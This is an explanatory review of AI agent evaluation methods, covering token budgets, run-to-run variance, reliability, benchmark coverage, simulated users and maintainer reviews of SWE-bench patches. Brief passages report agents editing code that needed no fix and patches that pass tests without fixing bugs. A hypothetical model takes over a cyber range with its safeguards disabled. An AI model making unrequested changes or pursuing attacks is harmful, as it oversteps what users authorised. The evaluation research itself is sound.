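Every evaluation has to limit how long an agent can run. If the agent runs out of tokens or time, the grader records a failure, even if the agent was a few steps from finishing.

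In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave six models far more tokens than usual. They used the same simple scaffold throughout and ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five times without.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
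|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks, so the gain amounts to about one and a half tasks. The increases in the limits also range from less than twofold on SWE-bench Pro to more than 600-fold on HealthBench. Still, the HealthBench score barely changed, so its usual limit seems adequate for this scaffold.

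The number of answers an agent may submit is another kind of budget. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999, and on the benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers they counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. On SWE-bench Pro, resubmitting raised the success rate by 14.4 percentage points over the first answer alone, and most of that gain came within four submissions. Like pass@k, this measure suits only jobs where someone can check each attempt.

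Newer models made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more often. A fixed limit that was adequate for an older model can therefore understate progress. In a separate set of cyberattack exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to measure what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

More reasoning effort doesn't always raise an agent's score. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort settings 36 times, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 comparisons. Their abstract says accuracy fell in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If extra reasoning made no difference, chance alone would produce equal or lower accuracy about half the time or slightly more, so the result suggests a small average benefit at best and doesn't show harm. The result was similar in *InfoOrgBench* (2026),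 a newer test in which agents organise scattered information. Higher effort made GPT-5.6 Terra use 12% more tokens and changed its score by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7).

The value of extra time can also depend on the model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents find and operate specialised scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. They tested every combination of five settings: the information given to the agent, how it reasoned, how firmly it was prompted to check its work, the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes), and the model (one of three Qwen models). For each task, they ran each of the 432 combinations five times.

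More time helped all three models finish more often. It raised the average score of the largest model but lowered the averages of the two smaller ones. This could be partly because only finished runs received a score, so a longer limit lets some poor runs into the average. But the pattern largely held among combinations that finished under every limit. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that a weaker agent may spend the extra time on an unproductive approach and then submit the result.

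In these runs, the information given to the agent mattered more than the choice of model. In a repeat of the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most. Evaluators can't find one setting that is best for all models and then attribute the remaining differences to ability alone.

Taking cost into account changes which agent looks best. Kapoor and colleagues found that the most expensive model was among the best choices for its price on only one of nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of website use, two agents differed by only two points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as an example of how scaffolds affect cost, but the agents also used different models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), so the scaffold doesn't account for the whole difference.

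### How much results vary between runs

Suppose an agent attempts each of T tasks once, and its chance of passing task i is pᵢ. If the attempts are independent, the standard deviation of its score from one run of the benchmark to the next is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / T

Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails don't add to the run-to-run variation in its score. If the agent has an even chance on 100 of 500 tasks and is certain to pass or fail the rest, the standard deviation of its score is 1 percentage point. With 10 such even-chance tasks out of 50, it is about 3.2 points, and the difference between two such agents would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A three-point lead on a 50-task benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

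*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured run-to-run variation in 60,000 runs with three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its most likely next token, didn't remove the variation.

An agent's total score can stay stable across runs even when many of its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the open model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 out of 100, but 16 of the scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others, with the gains and losses mostly cancelling out. A stable average is therefore much more useful for comparing agents' overall scores than for predicting whether an agent will complete a particular job.

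Wiedmann and colleagues found even more variation. In 42% of their combinations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Among serious attempts, differences between combinations accounted for 46% of the variance in scores, and the other 54% came from variation between repeated runs of the same combination. If ρ is the share due to differences between combinations, averaging k runs raises that share to kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.46, averaging five runs raises it to about 0.81, which fits their advice to use about five.

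Other agents vary much less. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It fully completed 42 tasks in every run, two in four of the five runs and six in none. Its average success rate was 87.2%, close to both the share of tasks it completed at least once (pass@5, 88.0%) and the share it completed every time (pass^5, 84%). By contrast, in three runs of the 32 easy tasks in *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 tasks at least once but only 7 every time. Evaluators need a few repeated runs to find out how much an agent's results vary.

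Zhang and colleagues traced GPT-4o's inconsistency on ComtradeBench's duplicates task to one mistake. The agent began by requesting page 0, although page numbering starts at 1. The service rejected the request but marked the error as worth retrying. In 14 of 30 runs, the agent eventually tried page 1 and got everything right. In the other 16, it repeated the bad request and then submitted no data. A clearer error message might have changed GPT-4o's average score considerably.

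### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* whether agents have become more dependable as their accuracy has improved. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures.

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources.
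- Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier reviewers had found sound. Each agent did every task five times. In further runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, renamed fields and reworded the instructions. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

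Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents became better at judging how likely they were to succeed overall, and the newest models broke fewer rules. But agents' outcomes remained inconsistent, and many agents coped with broken tools but still had trouble with reworded instructions.

Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from the measures used. If p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task, outcome consistency for that task is (2p̂ − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs scores 1. If a later model succeeds in three of five runs, the score drops to 0.04, although most users would prefer the later model. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower measured consistency for a while. The measures for tool failures and changed formats also started near their maximum for most models,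 so they had little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark and note that others might give different results.

McFadyen and colleagues report a more favourable trend. On five of the six benchmarks where they measured it, newer models succeeded more often on tasks that they had solved in at least two separate runs. This measure ignores tasks that a model never solves, while the other measure counts them as perfectly consistent, so the two results are compatible. GPT-6 Astra's results on the 50 computer-use tasks would give an outcome consistency of about 0.97, but this covers only one model on one benchmark.

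### Agents that are consistently wrong

A consistent agent can make the same mistake every time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, but only 44% of its patches passed the tests. All five of its patches failed on 19 of the 50 tasks, and all five of Llama 4's failed on 33. Monitoring only whether the agent finished would have shown almost no failures.

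Mehta argues that the agents misread the problem in the same way each time. Failed patches for the same task resembled each other far more than patches for different tasks did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two patches for the same bug are likely to edit the same files and use the same names. Comparing the failed patches with successful ones for the same task would be more informative. SWE-bench Verified's unfair tests may also have caused some of the repeated failures.

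Another of Mehta's experiments avoids that problem. He applied the correct fix before the agent started, then gave the agent the original bug report. Nothing needed fixing, but the four models still edited the code in 60% to 90% of runs.

Repeating a task and taking a majority vote doesn't fix this kind of error. In *InfoOrgBench*, a majority vote over three runs changed the average score by only half a point, at three times the cost. Picking the best of the three runs added 4.5 points, but this requires an answer key, which users don't have for new problems.

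### Whether rankings are safer than scores

If scores vary this much, it might be better to trust only the agents' ranking, not their absolute scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) provides the best case for this. Ndzomga wanted to make evaluation cheaper by running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Using data from eight benchmarks, he tested how well the remaining tasks predicted each agent's score and rank on the full benchmark.

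Predictions of agents' scores were much less accurate when the agents used a scaffold that hadn't contributed to the choice of tasks. R², the share of variance explained, was 0.65, compared with 0.90 in the easiest test. The predicted order of the agents remained more accurate, with a rank correlation with the true order (1 means identical) of between 0.90 and 0.96 across all the tests. With an unfamiliar scaffold, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order.

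Ndzomga's result is compatible with the changes of rank on τ-bench, because he compared a short test with a long test of the same agents, each in its own scaffold. His result doesn't show that models would keep their order if they all moved to another scaffold.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models on the same tasks agreed across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench's hard version. The intervals are wide (0.004 to 0.577 for the lower figure), but they don't overlap. Kapoor and colleagues had already found that Claude models did better on Online Mind2Web in one scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in the other, which probably explains the low agreement there. Yet Ndzomga found that a short version of Online Mind2Web reproduced the full benchmark's ranking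 of agents with a rank correlation above 0.90, even with an unfamiliar scaffold. A short version can therefore reproduce a benchmark's ranking very well even when that ranking is a poor guide to how the models would rank in another scaffold.

*SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and neither scaffold was consistently better. By contrast, *Coding Agents Have Converged* fitted a statistical model to SWE-bench scores in which each scaffold adds the same number of points to every AI model, so their ranking never changes. It explained 98.9% of the variance, but it had 16 adjustable parameters and only 20 scores to fit, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

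Rankings are therefore fairly reliable for comparing agents with very different scores, as long as the scaffold and grader stay the same. They are least reliable among the top agents, where the differences are small and people most want an answer. A buyer also needs an absolute score, rather than a ranking, to judge whether the top agent is good enough.

Estimating absolute scores can also be cheap. Ndzomga chose tasks of medium difficulty, which separate agents well but don't represent the whole benchmark. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, instead chose tasks to cover different categories. With 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they estimated the full score of an agent based on GPT-5.2 Codex to within 0.8 points and cut the cost from $225 to $47. That is one of their better examples, but the same method had the lowest typical error on five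 of ten benchmarks when they ran a fifth of the tasks. The estimate still applies only to that model in that scaffold, under the full benchmark's limits.

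## Whether benchmark tasks resemble the work agents are given

An accurate benchmark score helps an employer only if the benchmark's tasks resemble the employer's work. A benchmark can have coverage (content validity) without realism (ecological validity), or the reverse. A test with one airline's real customers and refund requests would be very realistic but would cover very little. A benchmark could include every occupation and still give the agent tidier files and clearer instructions than a real office would.

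### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. The researchers used O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation, to list 23 job families, such as management and legal work, and 41 skills, such as getting information. Together the benchmarks had 72,342 tasks. Many were alike, so the researchers sampled the larger benchmarks in batches until new batches added little variety, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 labelled each of these with the job families and skills it involved. Two people checked 90 of the tasks, with about 90% agreement.

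Programming dominates the benchmarks, but computer and mathematical jobs make up only 7.6% of US employment. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch somewhat, because total employment includes nursing, construction and other physical work that a software agent can't do. But the benchmarks also include little of some kinds of work that people do mostly on computers.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
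|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks are just as lopsided in the skills they test. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Few of their tasks involve dealing with other people, which most jobs require.

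Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%). SWE-bench covers three, and GDPval, one of the broadest sets of professional tasks, covers 11. Even these figures overstate coverage, because a single task is enough for a job family to count as covered. Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmark makers choose work that is easy to describe and check. This is plausible, but their data show only which job families are covered, not why.

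Poor coverage can push a score either way. Let v be the share of a benchmark's tasks that belong to some kind of work, w the share of an employer's work that does, and s the agent's success rate at it. The benchmark then misstates the agent's overall success by

Σ (v − w)s

summed over all kinds of work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of programming tasks and 40% of everything else. A benchmark that is three-quarters programming gives it 70%, but a company where programming is a tenth of the work would see 44%. If the agent were better at the other work, the benchmark would underrate it instead. Overrating seems more likely in practice, because developers work hardest on what the benchmarks measure.

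The company could correct for this by reweighting the results if it knew the agent's success rate on each kind of work. But it would need enough tasks of each kind to measure those rates, and legal work's 0.3% comes to only about 58 examples across all 43 benchmarks.

### What coding benchmarks set out to measure

Benchmarks include plenty of programming tasks, but programming involves different activities, and coding benchmarks cover some much better than others. Berndt and colleagues compared what these benchmarks are meant to measure with what they score, though they had to infer the aims of most of them.

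| Benchmark | Ability it is meant to measure | Stated or inferred | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | Stated | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software engineering | Stated | Pass rate |
| SWE-Atlas | Software engineering | Inferred | Pass rates |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software development | Inferred | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | Coding | Inferred | Pass rate and rubric score |
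| SWE-bench Multimodal | Bug fixing | Inferred | Pass rate |
| Terminal-Bench | Use of the command line | Inferred | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | Web development | Inferred | Share of user workflows that work |

Broad labels can overstate what a benchmark measures. SWE-bench Pro gives an agent existing code to change and runs tests on the result. A high score is evidence that the agent can implement a change someone else has described, but not much evidence about the rest of software development. A pass rate on bug fixes better supports a narrower label, such as "bug fixing".

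Two of the benchmarks go further than the rest. Of SWE-Atlas's 284 tasks, 124 are questions about a body of code, 90 involve writing tests and 70 involve reorganising code. FrontierCode's rubric also covers the quality of the agent's tests and whether it kept to the job it was given, and an agent that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Both rely partly on a language model as judge, so they gain breadth at the risk of more grading errors. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept the code is a further question, which needs evidence from outside the benchmark.)

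Reweighting is difficult here too. Berndt and colleagues found that, of seven of the benchmarks they checked, only four record each task's programming language and only two record its difficulty. A company that writes mostly C++ would often have to work out for itself which tasks were relevant. The study is preliminary, and one researcher did the labelling with help from a language model. It didn't audit how the benchmarks' makers had validated them, so a missing statement of purpose doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid.

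### How test conditions differ from working conditions

A benchmark task can come from the right occupation and still be a simplified part of that occupation's work. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 27% of tasks needed only one skill. Test conditions also differ from working conditions, and not all of these differences make the test easier.

| Usual test condition | Usual condition in deployment | Likely effect on the score |
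|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | Requests leave things out | Raises it |
| Few, tidy files | Old versions and conflicting records | Raises it |
| One attempt | Someone can send the work back | Lowers it |
| No colleague to ask | The agent can check a doubtful point | Lowers it, if the agent would have asked |
| Simulated user | Real people | Usually raises it |
| No consequences | Some mistakes are costly or permanent | Raises it relative to the value of the work |

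The first and fourth rows are linked. Benchmark makers write complete instructions partly because the agent has nobody to ask, so these two differences from real work may partly offset each other. When the instructions are incomplete and the grader accepts only one reading of them, the score is too low, as it was on the overspecified coding tasks.

Real requests are often incomplete. *RealClawBench* (2026) builds its tasks from recorded sessions with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, because other benchmarks don't directly test requests that depend on the state of the user's computer and on the user's unstated intentions. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), one common failure was to miss that a task was incomplete or impossible and carry on as if it had a solution, even though agents could consult a simulated user. A benchmark with only complete instructions would not reveal this weakness.

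How much it matters that a benchmark allows only one attempt depends on the job. McFadyen and colleagues' agents solved more of SWE-bench Pro when they could resubmit after a wrong answer, as an agent can when a programmer sends back its patch. For a job like making payments, where resubmitting doesn't undo a transfer to the wrong account, the benchmark's lack of consequences matters more, because pass-or-fail grading scores an agent that guesses wrong no lower than one that stops and admits it is stuck.

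### Simulated customers and real people

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. Two teams have replaced it with people, so this row of the table has the best available measurement.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%, about 14 points above its rate with people.

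One possible reason is that participants tended to write shorter, less polite messages than GPT-4o did when it played the customer. One participant, who wanted to return an air purifier, typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the agent asked for a name and postcode, and "I am not sure" when it asked which order. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and needed three. Overall, 29% of the participants' messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of the participants' messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

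Other researchers had trained four models to act like users or people, and the agent succeeded less often with these models than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task's instructions. A simulator that makes the agent fail more often is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

A simulator can also behave unlike a person and still give roughly the right success rates, so its realism and the accuracy of its scores need separate checks. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success with a simulator and with people. The gap was 9.6 points for GPT-4o, compared with 8.1 between different groups of human participants. Despite its politeness, GPT-4o therefore predicted the agent's success nearly as well as another group of people would have. With GPT-5.1 as the customer,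 the gap was 17.2 points, although GPT-5.1 resembled people more closely in its style and its reactions to errors.

Telling a simulated user to be more difficult didn't make it match real users. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and push back. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved towards the human level, but it expressed doubt about twice as often as people did, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

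Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a smaller set of tasks with a more varied group of people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times GPT-4o succeeded in five runs as both agent and customer. The average success rate with the simulator was 50% by design. With US participants it was 45.2%, an overall difference of about five percentage points. This difference was small because errors in opposite directions cancelled; the error at each difficulty level averaged 15.1 points. On the tasks where GPT-4o had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator three times in five, it succeeded with people only 39% of the time.

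Part of the result on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time will fail it five times in a row about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), so some tasks were probably put in the hardest group by chance and would have looked easier on a second try, whether or not people were involved. The fall from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, though it is based on three tasks.

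The success rate also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants over 55, the difference was nearly 19 percentage points, although one of the two groups had only 22 people. Seshadri and colleagues found no significant differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. A company can't use the success rate from one simulated customer to work out the rates for customers who differ from the simulated one or from each other.

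The evidence in favour of simulators is narrower. AppWorld-UL reports a manual check of 312 replies from its simulated user, of which only four were judged wrong. The agent's score ranged from 39.2 to 44.5 across three OpenAI models playing the user, which the paper describes as stable. But a correct reply can still be much clearer than what a busy customer would write. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) addresses this by taking its user profiles from real conversations and including awkward users as well as ideal ones.

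Even the people in these studies were role-playing, with no money or real flight at stake. Zhou and colleagues also discarded conversations in which a language model rated the acting or the survey answers as poor. Real customers may well be even harder for agents to handle, particularly those who press an agent to break the rules.

The participants who replaced the simulator also thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's grader failed. They had no answer key, so some were probably content with a wrong booking or a refund that the rules forbid. Others may have been right, because many of the airline tasks have faulty reference answers. An airline would care about both the grader's result and the customer's opinion, though neither is reliable here.

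### ShellBench and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks are meant to resemble real work more closely, one based on what people ask assistants to do and the other on work clients have paid freelancers to do.

To build *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) began with 10,456,576 requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. They grouped similar requests automatically, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a short scenario for each of 233 coherent groups. Developers then invented a workspace to fit a scenario, with emails, receipts, calendars and chat logs, and wrote a task around it. Two people reviewed each workspace, and two others reviewed the finished task. The tasks therefore reflect the subjects of real requests, but their files and exact wording are invented.

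Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index* mostly from real freelance projects, which they bought from the freelancers who had completed them. Each project includes the original brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects cover fields such as animation, architecture, product design and data analysis.

| | ShellBench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
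| Tasks | 100 everyday requests | 240 freelance projects |
| Typical size (median) | A 43-word request, with 188 files in most workspaces | 11.5 hours of human work, worth $200 |
| Grader | A language model for 90 tasks, code for 10 | Three people, by majority vote |
| A pass requires | Meeting every criterion | Work at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best agent | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra, average of all settings) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

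One ShellBench task shows how much the grading rule matters. The agent has to pick a restaurant for the evening using 180 files. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email says that a private party has booked it. Another restaurant has a free table, but at the wrong branch. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220. In another 518, they failed only because they didn't name all the files behind the decision, which the user had explicitly asked for. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. These are real failures, but most people would still have found the recommendation useful. Criteria of this kind appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so the overall score may understate how often the agents are useful.

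The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also makes errors. When people regraded a sample of its decisions, they upheld 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. Because an attempt fails if it misses a single criterion, some good work got no credit. GPT-6.1 Sol also came third among the 19 models tested, and whether it favours its own work is an open question.

Koc and colleagues ran the models in five scaffolds, for a total of 84,600 attempts. Within one scaffold, the best and worst models typically differed by 47.9 points, while for one model, the best and worst scaffolds typically differed by 8.3. Among the top five models, the difference between scaffolds was larger than the difference between models, at 9.6 points compared with 7.9. The top five are bound to score close together because they were selected by score, but they are also the models a buyer would be choosing between.

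ShellBench leaves out professional work and work in graphical interfaces. The agent receives one written request and submits its result, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent asks sensible questions. Every task counts equally, regardless of how common the request behind it is. Because the original requests are private, outsiders can't check how well the 100 tasks represent them.

Mazeika and colleagues left out some kinds of work, mostly because they needed a test that works the same way every time. They ruled out in advance 21 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance marketplace they used, and the final projects cover 23. They excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), work that judges can't easily assess in a web browser (such as back-end programming), and anything that requires talking to the client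 or working in a team. Client communication and teamwork are a large part of freelancing, and Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks in general are weakest there.

The remaining projects are cleaner than a freelancer's usual work. Every brief had enough information to finish the job, and every project had ended in something the researchers considered a success, so jobs that collapsed because the client kept changing the request are excluded. This selection favours the agents, but some freelancers may have improved their work after comments from the client, while the agents had to match it without any.

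In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were cheaper than average, so it earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that most remote work was far beyond the agents of the time. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed that model at 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Even a realistic benchmark's results describe only the agents tested, and the original conclusion, though sound at the time, is now badly out of date.

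Grading also gets harder as scores rise. In the first round, the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but when agents complete only about 2% of projects, two judges who each passed a random 2% would agree 96% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well judges agree on work that is good enough to argue about. They also spent an average of 11 minutes on each project, which is enough to notice an eight-second video where the client asked for eight minutes, but perhaps not to find a subtle error in an engineering design.

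### A cyberattack test with its conditions stated

No test reproduces every condition of use, so the people who design one need to state where it differs. Suppose researchers test a model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and the model takes over the network in every run. They report that the model's safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the model more initial access than intended.

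All three conditions make success more likely, but they affect the conclusion differently. Turning the safeguards off is right for measuring what the model can do, and what an attacker could do after getting past them, but it makes the result a poor estimate of what an ordinary user could do with the public product. Because there were no defenders, the result applies only to networks where nobody is watching or nobody reacts in time. The extra access was an accident and not something the researchers meant to test, although some real attackers do start with stolen access. Only a rerun without it would show how much it helped.

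The same test could also be harder than a real attack in some ways. Suppose the model had no human help, whereas a real attacker could step in when it got stuck, and the researchers had secured the network well without planting a weakness for it to find. The result would then be strong evidence that this model can take over a well-secured network that nobody is defending, from that starting point. It wouldn't establish the model's odds of success against a company with a security team on duty. Nobody could work out those odds by lowering the score, because some differences make the test easier than a real attack and others make it harder.

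## How well scores predict results outside the benchmark

A benchmark can closely resemble real work and still be a poor predictor of how well agents do that work. Few people have checked this by comparing agents' scores with what the agents later do outside the test. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of teams that run agents for real users, found that 75% of its case-study teams used no benchmark. They relied on live experiments, user feedback and monitoring, so they had no benchmark scores to compare with their agents' results.

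### What a test of predictive validity needs

To test whether a benchmark score predicts results in deployment, researchers have to choose the tasks, grader and weights before they know those results. Otherwise they can adjust these choices until the score fits, and that fit doesn't show whether the score will predict the next agent's results. They also have to measure the results independently of the score. If the same model grades both the benchmark and the live conversations, and it gives longer answers higher marks, the two sets of marks will agree even if customers don't find those answers better.

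The comparison also needs enough agents, and the agents have to differ. Here are six hypothetical ones.

| Agent | Benchmark score | Success in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 22% |
| B | 45% | 35% |
| C | 60% | 44% |
| D | 78% | 58% |
| E | 79% | 60% |
| F | 80% | 56% |

The correlation between the two columns (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 is none) is 0.99 for all six agents but −0.50 for the top three. If each deployment figure comes from 100 jobs, luck alone gives it a standard deviation of about 5 points, so agent F could easily have succeeded in 61 jobs instead of 56. Those five extra successes would barely change the correlation for all six agents, but they would raise the correlation for the top three to 0.98, making the benchmark look nearly perfect for those agents instead of misleading.

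The reason is that the top agents differ by less than the error in measuring them. If v is the variance in the agents' true ability, and each of the two measurements adds an independent error with variance e, the expected correlation is about

v / (v + e)

Suppose a benchmark's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, and so a variance of 9. If the agents' abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, ability accounts for 225/234, or 0.96, of the variance in scores. If that standard deviation is only 1.5 points, the share falls to 2.25/11.25, or 0.20, even though the benchmark is equally accurate. Scores also look less predictive when a company deploys only the agents that scored well, because it never sees how the others would have done.

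Any reported correlation therefore needs an interval. For n independent agents and a correlation r, an approximate 95% interval is

tanh(artanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

If benchmark scores and outside results have a measured correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval is −0.48 to 0.98 with five agents, 0.37 to 0.87 with 20, and 0.52 to 0.82 with 50. The uncertainty is often larger because successive versions of one agent aren't independent.

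A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that benchmark scores match how often agents succeed in deployment. All six agents in the table do worse in deployment than on the benchmark, by 8 to 24 points. A company that needed 75% success and trusted the scores would choose D, E or F and fall short of that rate. To predict success rates as well as the ranking, researchers have to calibrate the scores by fitting the relationship between score and outcome on some agents, then checking the size of its errors on others.

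### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

SWE-bench Verified grades a patch by running tests, whereas in a real project maintainers decide whether to accept it. In March 2026, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR published a comparison of the two. They recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

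The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all run in the same scaffold. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the 31 that had failed served as a separate check. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch (add it to the project) or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

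Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent when they review anyone's code, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%.

After correcting for the reviewers' strictness, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with it, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

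METR's intervals don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure is based on 47 patches, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. With these two values, the average gap would be about 16 and 30 points respectively, which is large either way.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, and OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests are too strict. If a fifth of the failed patches were good, and maintainers merged half of those, the gap would shrink by about four points.

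The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: some didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality (for example, too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions). In the first two cases, the patches had passed the tests despite being incorrect. In the third, the code may have worked but didn't meet a standard that the tests don't cover.

The mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 had far fewer outright test failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional patches that passed weren't good enough in quality, so its merge rate was barely higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

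The effect on GPT-5 is easiest to see in the models' time horizons (the length of task that each completes half the time).

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

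GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last in the maintainers' reviews. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.46, but with only five models the interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.95, which is too wide to tell whether the tests rank the models correctly. The columns also aren't independent, because a patch that failed the tests counted as rejected. METR warns that most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length, so some of these horizons are extrapolations.

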